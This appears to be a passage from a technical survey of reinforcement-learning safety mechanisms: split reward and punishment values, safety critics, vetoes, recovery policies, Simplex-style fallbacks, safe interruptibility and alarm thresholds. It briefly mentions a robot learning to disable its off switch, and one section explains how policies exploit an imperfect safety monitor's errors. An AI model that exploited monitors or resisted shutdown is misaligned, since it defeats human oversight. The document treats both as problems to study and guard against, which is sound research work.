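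A follow-up to the robot-arm experiment shows how much tuning can matter. In *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter tried four formulas for how the damage signal grows as a joint nears its limit. For each formula, a genetic algorithm improved 32 sets of training settings over 50 generations. The table gives the total reaching error over 100 test movements, in metres.

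| Formula | Damage subtracted from reward: best | Average | Damage as an input: best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On or off | 1.56 | 10.77 | 1.50 | 6.71 |
| Linear | 1.53 | 7.38 | 1.45 | 4.67 |
| Abrupt exponential | 1.55 | 8.94 | 1.43 | 4.77 |
| Smooth exponential | 1.51 | 4.87 | 1.42 | 5.83 |

With the best settings, the arms that lost reward for damage were almost as accurate as the others, with roughly 15 millimetres of error per movement compared with 14 to 15. Their average results were worse for three of the four formulas, though results varied widely within each group. This suggests that a combined reward can work well on this task but good settings are harder to find. Subtracting the damage signal from the reward again slowed learning, but Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues used a single value in both designs, so the experiment does not show that a robot needs separate values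 for reward and punishment.

### Two policies that shape each other

In Deep MaxPain, the two halves learn largely independently and meet only when the agent acts. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, made each policy influence the other during learning. The reward-seeking policy π maximises

expected sum of γᵗ [ r₊ − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_c) ]

Here π_c is its companion, the pain-avoiding policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. This term penalizes the reward-seeking policy for differing from the pain-avoiding one, and the penalty is large when η is small. The pain-avoiding policy uses the reward-seeking one as its companion in much the same way.

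The solution multiplies the companion's probability for each action by exp(ηQ₊). An example with one policy held fixed shows how this differs from averaging the two policies.

| | Stairs | Long route | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking policy alone | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Pain-avoiding policy | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Product, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

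The average still favors the stairs, even though the pain-avoiding policy almost rules them out. The product favors the long route, which is acceptable under both policies. The coupling also affects the values, because when the program passes gains back to earlier states, it gives less weight to those that follow an action the pain-avoiding policy would rarely take.

Wang and Uchibe first trained the two policies separately in the U-shaped maze, then used each as a fixed companion for the other. As η fell, the reward-seeking policy became more cautious and the pain-avoiding policy took more account of the goal. When both learned together, the reward-seeking policy relied too heavily on its first estimates early in training. This stopped losses from spreading back, and the agent took shortcuts that ignored the risk of collision. To fix this, they blended each companion with a policy that gives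 every action the same probability. Over five runs, giving this uniform policy a share of 0.3 to 0.6 produced the best balance of short paths and few collisions.

The researchers also changed how the agent stores experience. An agent that avoids pain collects few examples of it. Lipton and colleagues addressed this forgetting problem with a danger buffer, while Wang and Uchibe sort steps by which policy would have been more likely to take them. If the pain-seeking policy would take an action with probability 0.6 and the reward-seeking policy with probability 0.2, the action's score is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. Steps with high scores go into the buffer for training the loss value, and the rest go into the buffer for gains. In a larger maze with three rooms, agents with separate buffers learned faster and collided less than agents with a single buffer or none. Separate buffers helped most when the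 coupling was strong, where the other agents often reverted to risky shortcuts.

In the simulated robot mazes, the DQN took the longest paths and collided most often. Soft Q-learning, using the plain average, collided much less than the DQN but took longer paths than the MaxPain methods. Soft Deep MaxPain learned to avoid collisions early, though its collision rate varied more in the three-room maze. The coupled version learned slightly more slowly at first, but its collision rates were then steadier and its path lengths were competitive. These comparisons again rest on five runs per method.

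The coupling may not explain the steadier results. The best settings in the robot mazes were η = 1,000 and a share of 0.6 for the uniform policy. With five actions, as in the 2024 mazes, each companion probability is then at least 0.6 ÷ 5 = 0.12. The coupling can therefore lower the value passed back at each step by at most −ln(0.12) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.002 points. Even at every step, this would total only about 0.2 points with a discount factor of 0.99, in a task where the goal is worth 5. That is enough to decide between actions with nearly equal values, which are common early in training, but not between actions whose values clearly differ. The coupled agent's extra network outputs for its policies may also have contributed to the steadier results. Testing an agent with the same outputs and a uniform companion would help separate the two explanations.

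### When the task changes

Separate values have a clearer advantage when rewards move but dangers stay where they are. Suppose the delivery door moves to another floor. A robot with one value has to relearn its estimates around the stairs, while a MaxPain robot only has to relearn its gain values. Its loss values don't depend on its usual route, so they remain correct when the route changes, but they are pessimistic because they assume the worst case.

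Dangers that disappear are harder to handle because an agent that avoids a danger gets no evidence that it has become harmless, whether the agent learns one value or two. Fujita and colleagues made the walls painless after 500 episodes and tracked how quickly each learner's values for the walls recovered. OVaRLAP's values recovered faster than those of both MaxPain and the standard learner. Generalisation helps because one harmless collision also corrects the estimates for other walls.

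Splitting the values also lets the agent change its caution without relearning anything. In the robot mazes, the robot compared the two values in its current state, and the pain-avoiding policy took over when the possible loss was larger than the possible gain, like a momentary alarm. The weight on losses could instead behave like a mood, rising slowly after a run of bad outcomes and falling after a run of good ones. In the staircase example with γ₋ = 0.5, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 makes the robot turn back at the landing, and lowering it again makes the robot resume deliveries.

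A mood-like weight is useful when dangers tend to occur together. If the floors are wet today, a robot that slips in one corridor has good reason to be careful in the others. But the weight applies to every choice at once, so a broken wheel or a single badly placed box could also make the robot avoid safe routes.

### Where zero lies

In a task that never ends, adding the same number of points to every reward should make no difference. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 2 points per step raises the value of every policy by 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20, so the best policy is still the best. The essay on Reducing Suffering makes the same point about a simple agent with a fixed lifespan. (In a task that the agent can end early, extra points for every step would give it a reason to dawdle.)

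MaxPain does not have this property, because moving the zero point changes which outcomes count as losses. Suppose a robot has to choose one of two rooms and stay there. In the workshop, working earns 3 points a step, and a careless move loses 2. In the storeroom, the robot earns 2 points a step and nothing can hurt it.

| | Workshop, one value | Storeroom, one value | Workshop, MaxPain | Storeroom, MaxPain |
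|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 30 | 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 20 |
| 2 points added to every reward | 50 | 40 | 50 − 0 = 50 | 40 |

The robot with one value chooses the workshop in both cases. The MaxPain robot chooses the storeroom at first. After the addition, the careless move earns 0 points, so the loss disappears and the MaxPain robot switches to the workshop, even though the rooms are no safer.

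This is a serious problem if the designer chose the zero for convenience. Many tasks subtract a point for every step to encourage speed, as the two-bridge grid did, and MaxPain would treat each step as pain. The problem is much less serious if zero has a physical meaning, such as no damage, because nobody would have a reason to move it. A record with 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise is an example. Relabelling particular losses as gains is riskier than shifting the whole scale. The essay quotes Len Schubert's example of a robot that gets pleasure from nursing an injured leg and so would probably try to get injured.

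MaxPain also splits the reward after the environment has added it up. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 3 for scraping someone's leg on the same step. The total reward R is 7, which MaxPain splits into a gain of 7 and a loss of 0, so the penalty for the scrape never reaches the loss value. Recording harm separately from the start avoids this.

OVaRLAP splits prediction errors instead of rewards, which avoids a fixed zero. One set of connections changes when an outcome is better than expected, and another when it is worse. This follows a similar split between two types of cell in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward. But if a robot expects 20 points and gets 10, the error is negative even though nothing harmful happened. The negative half of such a system responds to smaller-than-expected rewards as well as to harm, so it is not a harm monitor.

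When an agent learns reward and punishment separately, one kind of learning can also fail while the other continues. Fujita and colleagues switched off OVaRLAP's learning from negative errors and added noise to its fixed connections, in a grid without painful walls. After 40,000 steps, some squares far from any goal had values higher than the goals' true reward. Each visit to a goal had raised those squares' values slightly through the noisy connections, and nothing lowered them again. The same noise did little harm when learning from negative errors was left on.

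### Shared inputs, shared mistakes

Two values are useful checks on each other only if their errors differ. Wang and Uchibe's 2026 coupled agent feeds camera images and laser readings into one shared encoder, a network that converts them into a compact description of the scene. The gain and loss networks both use that description. If the encoder represents a glass door as an open corridor, the gain value will be too high and the loss value will not reflect the danger.

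Suppose each value misses 10 per cent of hazards. If the misses are independent, both values miss the same hazard in 1 per cent of cases. But suppose the encoder omits the information both values need to detect 8 per cent of hazards, and each network independently misses about 2 per cent of the rest. Both values then miss just over 8 per cent of hazards, so adding the second value prevents less than a fifth of the misses a single value would make. Wang and Uchibe measured path lengths and collisions, which do not show how often both values miss the same hazard. Researchers could test this by showing the agent unfamiliar obstacles and counting the cases where both values are wrong.

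Sharing an encoder still has a practical benefit because harmful events are rare. A loss network whose encoder was trained on only a few hundred collisions would probably learn poor visual features, and training the encoder on gains as well gives it far more data. Sharing may be reasonable when the main goal is better learning, but a safeguard against perception errors needs separate networks and preferably a different sensor, such as a bumper switch.

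### Separate human judgements for language models

The same design can use people's judgements in place of sensors. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Each preference has to reflect both helpfulness and harm. In Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, people judge the two separately. One set of comparisons trains a reward model for helpfulness, and another trains a cost model for harm. The language model then learns to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, using an adjustable Lagrange multiplier.

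The zero point matters here too, and comparisons can't set it because they show only which of two answers is more harmful. Adding 5 to the cost of every answer would leave all the comparisons unchanged, but it could push a harmless model over the limit. To set the zero point, Safe RLHF also has people label individual answers as safe or unsafe. Training then pushes the cost above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones.

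Because costs can fall below zero, safe answers can offset a dangerous one. If the limit on average cost is zero, one answer with a cost of 4 is acceptable as long as four others each have a cost of −1. Making safe answers even safer can therefore allow a more dangerous one. MaxPain's rule of cutting each signal off at zero would prevent this, because no answer could have a negative cost. The designer would then have to set the limit slightly above zero, since a limit of exactly zero would forbid any chance of harm.

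Training the two models on separate labels doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. If both start from copies of the same language model, they may both fail to recognise an obscure chemical recipe as dangerous. The people who label the answers may also miss the danger, in which case their labels will train the cost model to rate the recipe as safe and the reward model to rate it as helpful.

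## How a danger signal changes what the agent does

The delivery robot's monitor outputs 0.02 for the short route and 0 for the long one. The program can use that output in four main ways. It can subtract a penalty from the reward during training, make risky actions less likely, veto them, or hand control to a second controller. These methods differ in what happens at the moment of danger and in what the main policy, which pursues deliveries, learns from it.

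### Four connections in the stairwell

A penalty comes after the agent acts, so it affects only later choices. Suppose the penalty is 100 times the monitor's output, which comes to 2 points each time the robot takes the short route. The robot still heads for the stairs at first, and the program subtracts the 2 points afterwards. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the short route takes 22 trips to fall from 9.8 to below the long route's 8. The robot then avoids the stairs even if someone switches the monitor off. The fear model and the Sidewalk agent both learn this way.

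A weighted vote takes effect immediately. The program multiplies the probability of each action by the chance that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the main policy picks the short route with probability 0.8 and the route has a 0.98 chance of being safe, the vote lowers the probability only to 0.797. If ice on the landing cut the chance of a safe crossing to 0.1, the vote would lower it to 0.29. Even then, a policy that was 99.9 per cent sure of the short route would still take it 99 per cent of the time. As long as the short route earns more points, training can therefore make the policy more confident until the monitor has almost no effect.

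A veto rejects an action when the monitor's output for it exceeds a limit. If the limit is 0.01, the program rejects the short route and the robot picks again from the remaining actions. *Learning to be Safe* used a filter of this kind. If the main policy learns only from the actions that the robot takes, its estimate for the short route stays at 9.8. It then proposes the stairs again on the next trip, and the robot will take them if the veto fails once.

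A hand-over helps most when the main policy has no good action to propose. Suppose the robot is on the landing, and every move its delivery policy proposes runs along the edge. With a veto alone, the robot can only take the least dangerous of these moves. A second controller can back the robot against the wall, which a policy trained on deliveries may never have learned to do. How the program records the rescue affects what the main policy learns from it.

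### Recovery RL

In 2020, most methods for safe reinforcement learning trained one policy to both pursue the task and avoid failure. Control engineers had already built separate safety controllers, but these needed a model of how the machine moves or an exact description of what to avoid. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) learned both the danger zone and the safety controller from experience.

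At every step, the task policy proposes an action, a_task. A safety critic like the one in *Learning to be Safe* estimates the discounted risk of failure, Q_risk, if the robot takes it. The robot then does the following, where ε is the limit and a_rec is the recovery policy's action:

- if Q_risk(s, a_task) ≤ ε, take a_task;
- otherwise, take a_rec.

The recovery policy chooses actions only to minimise Q_risk, regardless of the task. One version is a network that outputs an action directly. The other uses a learned model of the robot's motion to simulate 5 to 15 steps ahead and looks for the action sequence with the lowest total risk. The critic estimates risk under the two policies combined, so a spot near the edge can count as safe if the recovery policy reliably gets the robot out of it.

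After a rescue, the program also has to choose which action to record for the task policy. Suppose the robot is on the landing, its estimate for crossing is 9, and γ is 0.9. The task policy proposes crossing, and the recovery policy takes the robot back to the fork. If the program records the action the robot took, the estimate for turning back changes but the estimate for crossing stays at 9. At the fork, the short route is therefore still valued at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, slightly more than the long route's 8, so on every attempt the robot returns to the landing and the recovery policy turns it back.

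Recovery RL avoids the loop by relabelling the task policy's training data, pairing each action the policy proposed with the result that followed, even when the robot did something else. Crossing now appears to lead back to the fork, so the estimate for crossing settles at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The estimate for the short route falls to 6.48, and the robot takes the long one. The critic and the recovery policy still learn from the actions the robot took.

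Relabelling trains the task policy on the results of a rescue rather than a fall. This could go wrong if the recovery policy happened to help with the task. If it always moved the robot safely across the landing, proposing the most dangerous crossing would be a good way to reach the door.

Before task training began, the researchers gave the critic and the recovery policy recordings of failures. In the navigation tasks, they started the robot at random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the lifting tasks, where a gripper had to pick up a red block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random jolts when it got close. The recordings did not have to include any successes. The last column of the table shows how often the recovery policy was already in control when a failure occurred during task training. Where two figures appear,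 the first is for the direct network and the second is for the version that plans ahead.

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a failure | Later failures with recovery active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 and 2 | 8,000 each | 455 and 778 | Too few failures to compare |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83%, 86% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95%, 98% |
| Lifting a block beside a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55%, 27% |
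| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72%, 58% |
| Physical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

The physical robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. Using only images from an overhead camera, it had to bring the tip of an arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with six other methods in simulation. One ignored failures, and one subtracted a fixed penalty for each failure. Three others applied a penalty based on the critic's risk estimate, and the last combined such a penalty with the veto from *Learning to be Safe*. They scored each method by adding 1 to both its successes and its failures, then dividing the first by the second. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. On the physical robot, it scored about 3 times as high,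 but the only other methods tested there were the one that ignored failures and one with an adjustable risk penalty.

This score exaggerates differences when failures are rare. A method with 500 successes and 1 failure scores 250.5, while one with 500 successes and 9 failures scores 50.1. The researchers also chose the critic's discount factor and limit to suit Recovery RL and reused them for most of the other methods, though they tuned the other methods' penalties separately. Recovery RL still generally had few failures and about as many successes as the other methods. The main exception was the task with the moving arm, where it succeeded less often than the best alternative. In both lifting tasks, the version that planned ahead did much better than the direct network.

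In further tests on the first lifting task, the robot rarely succeeded without relabelling, as expected from the loop on the landing. It also did much worse without the recorded failures, though 1,000 recorded steps worked well in place of 20,000. Keeping the critic and recovery policy fixed during the task hurt performance less.

The last column of the table helps separate two faults. In the first lifting task, the critic almost always raised the alarm, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the accident or the alarm came too late. On the physical robot, every collision happened without an alarm. One possible reason is the critic's short horizon. With a discount factor of 0.55 and a limit of 0.05, it would allow an action that was certain to cause a collision six steps later.

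### Shielding a whole behavior

A monitor that looks further ahead can evaluate a course of action as a whole. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does this with a weighted vote on "options", which are behaviors that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction. The method builds on probabilistic logic shields, which use written rules and sensor readings to calculate the chance that a single action is safe. These shields can look further ahead only if someone supplies a model of how the world changes.

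The new method learns the safety of an option from experience:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) P(safe | s′, o) ) ]

Here o is the option and β(s′) is the probability that it ends on reaching state s′. An option is safe if its next step is safe and either the option ends there or the rest of it is safe too. If the short route is one option, with a single risky step that is 98 per cent safe, its safety at the fork is 0.98. The monitor therefore counts the full risk of 0.02 at the fork, whereas the safety critic with a discount factor of 0.7 reduced it to 0.002. But the monitor covers only the steps within the option, so if the option ended on the landing, its safety would be 1.

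An option's safety also doesn't depend on how often the main policy chooses it, so the monitor can learn from data collected under any main policy. This avoids the circular training that was a problem in *Learning to be Safe*.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated grid city. The agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal. Half of the runs took place at school time, when pedestrians stood on the shortest path. On a large map, the agent also had to avoid a military zone. On a smaller map, the agent had a 30 per cent chance at each step of repeating its last move, so braking near the pedestrians could fail.

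On the large map, a monitor trained beforehand kept violations close to zero. With a monitor that learned alongside the policy, the agent committed 83 per cent fewer violations than with a method that used an adjustable penalty for harm, and 87 per cent fewer than with the same options and no protection. The agent with the one-step shield also committed few violations there, but it never learned to reach the goal. On the smaller map, where both kinds of shield solved the task, shielding whole options cut violations by 98 per cent with prior training and by 75 per cent without it. The figures without prior training are the fairer comparison, since they include violations committed while the monitor was learning.

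The test conditions favored the method because the researchers supplied the options, correct safety rules and error-free sensors. A vote also leaves some chance of a dangerous choice.

### Quick monitors beside slow reasoners

Control engineers have long backed up a capable, complex controller with a simpler, more dependable one. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the complex controller normally runs the machine. Engineers can prove that the simple controller will keep the machine safe if it takes over while the machine is within a known set of states. A decision module checks whether the next command could take the machine out of that set and, if so, switches to the simple controller first.

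As in the reachability example, the delivery robot needs 0.5 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. If the module checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.1 metres before the next check, so the module has to switch to the brake while the robot is still at least 0.6 metres from the edge. This is a hand-over in which the monitor checks whether the brake can still stop the robot in time. Safety depends only on the brake and the switch, so nobody needs to prove anything about the complex controller, which could be a neural network.

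Simplex works well when engineers can describe the danger in advance. But a drone may be able to land on a roof that is on fire, and no limit on its speed or position rules this out. A large language model might recognise the problem, but the drone could crash while waiting for its answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines a fast detector with a slow language model to handle such cases.

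The fast detector uses a small language model to turn a description of the scene into a list of numbers, which it compares with stored lists from earlier, uneventful operation. The system raises an alarm if the scene's closest match in the store is weaker than that of 95 per cent of the normal examples. A larger language model then reasons about the scene and decides whether to continue and, if not, which fallback to use, such as landing in a field.

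While the drone waits, a planner calculates a path to each safe area, with all the paths identical for the first K steps. K is the longest time the language model should need. The drone follows this shared section, usually slowing down, so it can still reach whichever area the language model chooses. Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone reaches the chosen area within a fixed time after the alarm, provided that the answer arrives within K steps and the planner's model of the drone's motion is accurate.

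The table gives the average time each part took and the distance a drone would cover in that time at 2.5 metres per second, its average speed in one simulated flight.

| Part | Time in seconds | Distance in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| Small language model (MPNet) | 0.028 | 0.07 |
| Path planner | 0.023 | 0.06 |
| Medium language model (Mistral) | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning in steps | 3.10 | 7.8 |
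| GPT-4, reasoning in steps | 18.88 | 47 |

In 500 simulated scenarios, the system always reached the safe area that the language model chose. A planner that kept fallbacks open but did not account for the model's delay did so in 23 per cent of scenarios, and one that started planning only after detecting a dangerous event did so in 15 per cent. The simulations allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, less than half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's average response time in the timing tests. In tests with a real drone, the system diverted when another drone was on its landing spot, and hovered when the alternative was occupied too. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the detector, the language model correctly selected the planned landing.

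The 100 per cent figure measures only timing. In a separate test of judgement, using written descriptions of unusual flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89 per cent of the dangerous cases and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The fast detector also makes mistakes. In simulated driving scenes, the small model missed 31 per cent of anomalies. The medium model missed 5 per cent but took about 11 times as long.

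The detector also measures unfamiliarity, so it isn't strictly a harm monitor. It can raise an alarm about a harmless keyboard and miss a danger that was present throughout its normal experience. In Simplex, the simple part makes the final decision, but here it only provides time for a decision by the component that is hardest to verify.

### A language model that deletes its own mistakes

A language model can retract what it has written. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to output a command to delete a given number of tokens (words or parts of words) and continue from there. A separate program carries out the deletion, and a short delay in displaying the text lets it do this before the user sees the deleted passage.

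The researchers first inserted harmful passages into 300,000 otherwise good training examples and trained the models to respond with the right deletion. They then used reinforcement learning on the models' own answers. Another language model acted as a critic, marking harmful passages and judging the corrections, and the reward depended on the outcome.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | 1 |
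| Writes something harmful and leaves it in | −1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues well | 1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |

On a set of harmful requests, ordinary models gave harmful answers 24 to 28 per cent of the time, and the trained models 1 to 2 per cent. When an attacker inserted harmful text partway through an answer, the rates were 68 to 81 per cent for ordinary models and 3 to 7 per cent for trained ones. Training barely changed scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

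The critic acts through a penalty during training, but the finished model behaves more as if it had a built-in hand-over, deleting text without a signal from the critic. The model has little reason to avoid writing harmful text, because a successful correction receives the same reward as a clean answer. In one comparison, the rate of harmful output was 24 per cent for the ordinary model and 1 per cent for the trained model. When Sel and colleagues prevented the trained model from deleting anything, its rate rose to 18 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from repairing mistakes, so the model would be much less safe in a product that sent each word to the user immediately.

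### Interruptions that the agent should ignore

Recovery RL deliberately teaches the task policy about rescues, but sometimes a designer wants the agent not to learn from interventions. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying in boxes from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person then has to shut it down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. Going out therefore earns 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designer wants the boxes brought in. In other settings, a robot might learn to disable its off switch.

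Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy, and not as part of the environment. Whether the interruption affects learning then depends on the update rule. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that the agent takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose a supervisor turns the delivery robot back from the landing half the time. Crossing is worth 9 points there, and turning back is worth 7.2. Q-learning still values the short route at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 7.2) = 7.29, so the supervisor's interruptions make the robot switch to the long route. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning can be "safely interruptible", meaning that it eventually learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Sarsa lacks this property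 but gains it if, after an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the supervisor imposed. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data can introduce its own bias.

A robot that ignores interruptions in this sense keeps returning to the landing, which is the loop that relabelling prevents in Recovery RL. Whether a robot should learn from an interruption depends on why someone intervened. The delivery robot should learn from a rescue at the stairs because it is evidence about the route, but the warehouse robot should ignore interruptions due to rain, since rain is unrelated to the value of carrying boxes. A robot that faces both kinds of intervention needs to record them differently.

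The proof for Q-learning also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so it must sometimes ignore interruptions. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the agent ignores an interruption with probability c/√n after n visits to a state, where the designer chooses c between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the probability is 10 per cent after 100 visits and 1 per cent after 10,000. This might be acceptable when the interruption is meant to keep a robot out of the rain, but not when it is meant to stop the robot from falling down a staircase. A smaller c makes the agent ignore fewer interruptions but slows exploration. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover permanent damage.

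Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker result for an idealised agent in a much wider range of environments. They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can always be made safely interruptible. The option-shielding and backtracking experiments both used such methods. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended safe interruptibility to groups of agents, where interrupting one agent can also change what the others learn.

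### Training against an imperfect monitor

Byrnes's objection to a frozen classifier, that a policy trained against it tends to exploit its errors, applies to learned monitors in general. A dangerous shortcut earns more reward if the monitor misses it, so the policy can learn to use it without any intention to deceive. Suppose a building has 20 shortcuts as dangerous and as rewarding as the stairs, and the monitor independently misses each with a probability of 5 per cent. There is a 64 per cent chance that it misses at least one. If it does, a robot that explores thoroughly will find that shortcut and use it on every trip, so a small error rate can produce many falls.

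A penalty gives the policy the most information about the monitor's errors. Any drop in the monitor's output raises the reward slightly, so training can gradually move the policy towards situations that the monitor underrates. If the designer then removes the monitor, nothing checks the trained policy. A weighted vote provides similar information when training adjusts the policy through the vote, and the policy can also outweigh the monitor by becoming more confident.

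A veto gives the policy less information about the estimated risk, because cutting the estimate from 0.9 to 0.5 makes no difference if the limit is 0.01. But the veto treats all actions below the limit alike, so the policy may settle just under it, where small errors matter most. A hand-over has the same weakness. With relabelling, the policy also learns which proposals trigger a rescue, and it can avoid rescues either by staying safe or by finding dangers that the critic misses. The surgical robot's collisions without alarms could have happened because the policy exploited the critic in this way, or just because the critic was poor.

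One experiment suggests that exploitation is not always severe. Sel and colleagues repeated their training with a less accurate critic, which was right on 82 per cent of a set of 100 examples, compared with about 98 per cent for the original. The rate of harmful answers rose only from 1–2 per cent to 2–4 per cent. However, training kept pulling the models back towards the prepared examples of good corrections, which would have limited how far they drifted. Longer training without those examples might give a different result.

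Continuing to train the monitor, as Recovery RL does, can close gaps as the policy finds them, but usually only after a gap has caused a failure. A Simplex switch based on the physics of braking has fewer errors to exploit, but it covers only the dangers its engineers modelled. Designers can also train the policy without the monitor and add the monitor once the robot is in service. The policy then cannot adapt to the monitor's errors during training, but the robot has no protection while it learns.

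Researchers could measure exploitation by having people or a simulator label the dangerous actions a policy proposes before and after training, then comparing how many the monitor misses. They would need to count all proposed actions, not just those the robot takes, because any dangerous action that gets past a veto is a miss by definition.

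## How sensitive a danger signal should be

A veto or a hand-over needs a limit, such as the 0.01 at the stairwell, above which the program steps in. The right limit depends on how much an unnecessary stop disrupts the agent's work and how much harm a necessary one prevents. A designer who knows both can calculate it.

### The alarm rule

Suppose stopping costs the delivery robot 10 points in lost time and a fall costs 1,000. If p is the chance of a fall, carrying on loses 1,000p points on average. The robot should therefore stop when

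p × cost of harm > cost of stopping

With these figures, the threshold is a 1 per cent chance of a fall. Out of 100 alarms at exactly that threshold, 99 are false, because the robot would not have fallen if it had kept going. The 100 stops lose 1,000 points in total, the same number that the one fall they prevent would have lost.

The same rule may explain why the body's defences so often seem excessive. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, compares them to smoke detectors, whose false alarms do little harm compared with an undetected fire. In his example, a person hears a noise that a lion could have made. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. Nesse applies the principle to anxiety, vomiting and cough. It suggests why doctors can often suppress these responses safely,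 and why doing so is occasionally harmful, as when a patient who can't cough after surgery develops pneumonia.

Nesse's claim that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms is true only of noises right at the threshold. Animals also flee from noises that are more clearly dangerous. If half the noises that make an animal flee carry a 1 per cent chance of a lion and half carry a 21 per cent chance, 89 per cent of its responses are false alarms.

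The rule also assumes that there is only one possible response and that it gives complete protection. Suppose the robot can also slow down, which loses it 1 point and prevents half of all falls. Slowing down is better than carrying on when p is above 0.2 per cent, and stopping is better than slowing down only when p is above 1.8 per cent. Adding this option makes the robot react at lower values of p but stop less often.

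### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each alarm as a separate decision. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues showed in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (2017) that this can give the wrong answer when an animal meets danger repeatedly. In many of the situations they modelled, having more predators around could make prey less responsive to an ambiguous sign of danger, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

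For example, suppose the robot has to cross a landing, and whether the landing is crowded varies at random from minute to minute. The robot loses 10 points for each minute it waits. Crossing an empty landing is safe, but crossing through a crowd carries a 5 per cent chance of a fall, an average loss of 50 points. If the landing is crowded 10 per cent of the time, waiting for it to clear loses about 11 points on average, so the robot should wait. If it is crowded 90 per cent of the time, waiting loses 100 points on average, so the robot should cross at once. Under the simple rule, the robot would wait in both cases, because 5 per cent is above the 1 per cent threshold.

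The simple rule still works when each decision has little effect on later ones. *Coping with Danger and Deception* (Holen and Sherratt, 2021) reviews older models that allow for repeated encounters, in which more danger can make an animal either more or less cautious. A designer therefore has to work out which applies.

False alarms can also disrupt other work, besides taking time. Siepielski, Fallon and Boersma (2016), in *Predator olfactory cues generate a foraging–predation trade-off through prey apprehension*, exposed damselflies to the smell of fish, or of other damselflies that had seen a fish. The insects moved less and missed a larger share of the prey they tried to catch. If an alarm similarly disrupts the robot's other work, and each stop therefore loses 30 points in total, the threshold should be 3 per cent.

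### When danger is rare

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of dangerous crossings, in which the robot will fall unless it stops, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. If one crossing in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 100,000 crossings the detector catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, about 2 per cent, are right.

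The table shows what this means for a robot that stops at every alarm, with the same costs as before.

| Dangerous crossings | Alarms per 100,000 crossings | Alarms that are right | Points lost if the robot ignores alarms | Points lost if it always stops for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,900 | 16% | 1,000,000 | 109,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,090 | 1.9% | 100,000 | 55,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,009 | 0.2% | 10,000 | 50,590 |

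At 1 in 1,000, the robot should stop even though 98 per cent of the alarms are false, because the 1.9 per cent chance that an alarm is real is above the threshold. At 1 in 10,000, stopping for alarms causes five times as much loss as ignoring them. The break-even point is about 1 in 1,900. A detector that is worth using in a busy building could therefore do more harm than good in a quiet one, even if it is equally accurate in both. At 1 in 1,000, a supervisor also sees about 53 false stops for each real danger, and may lose patience and switch the detector off.

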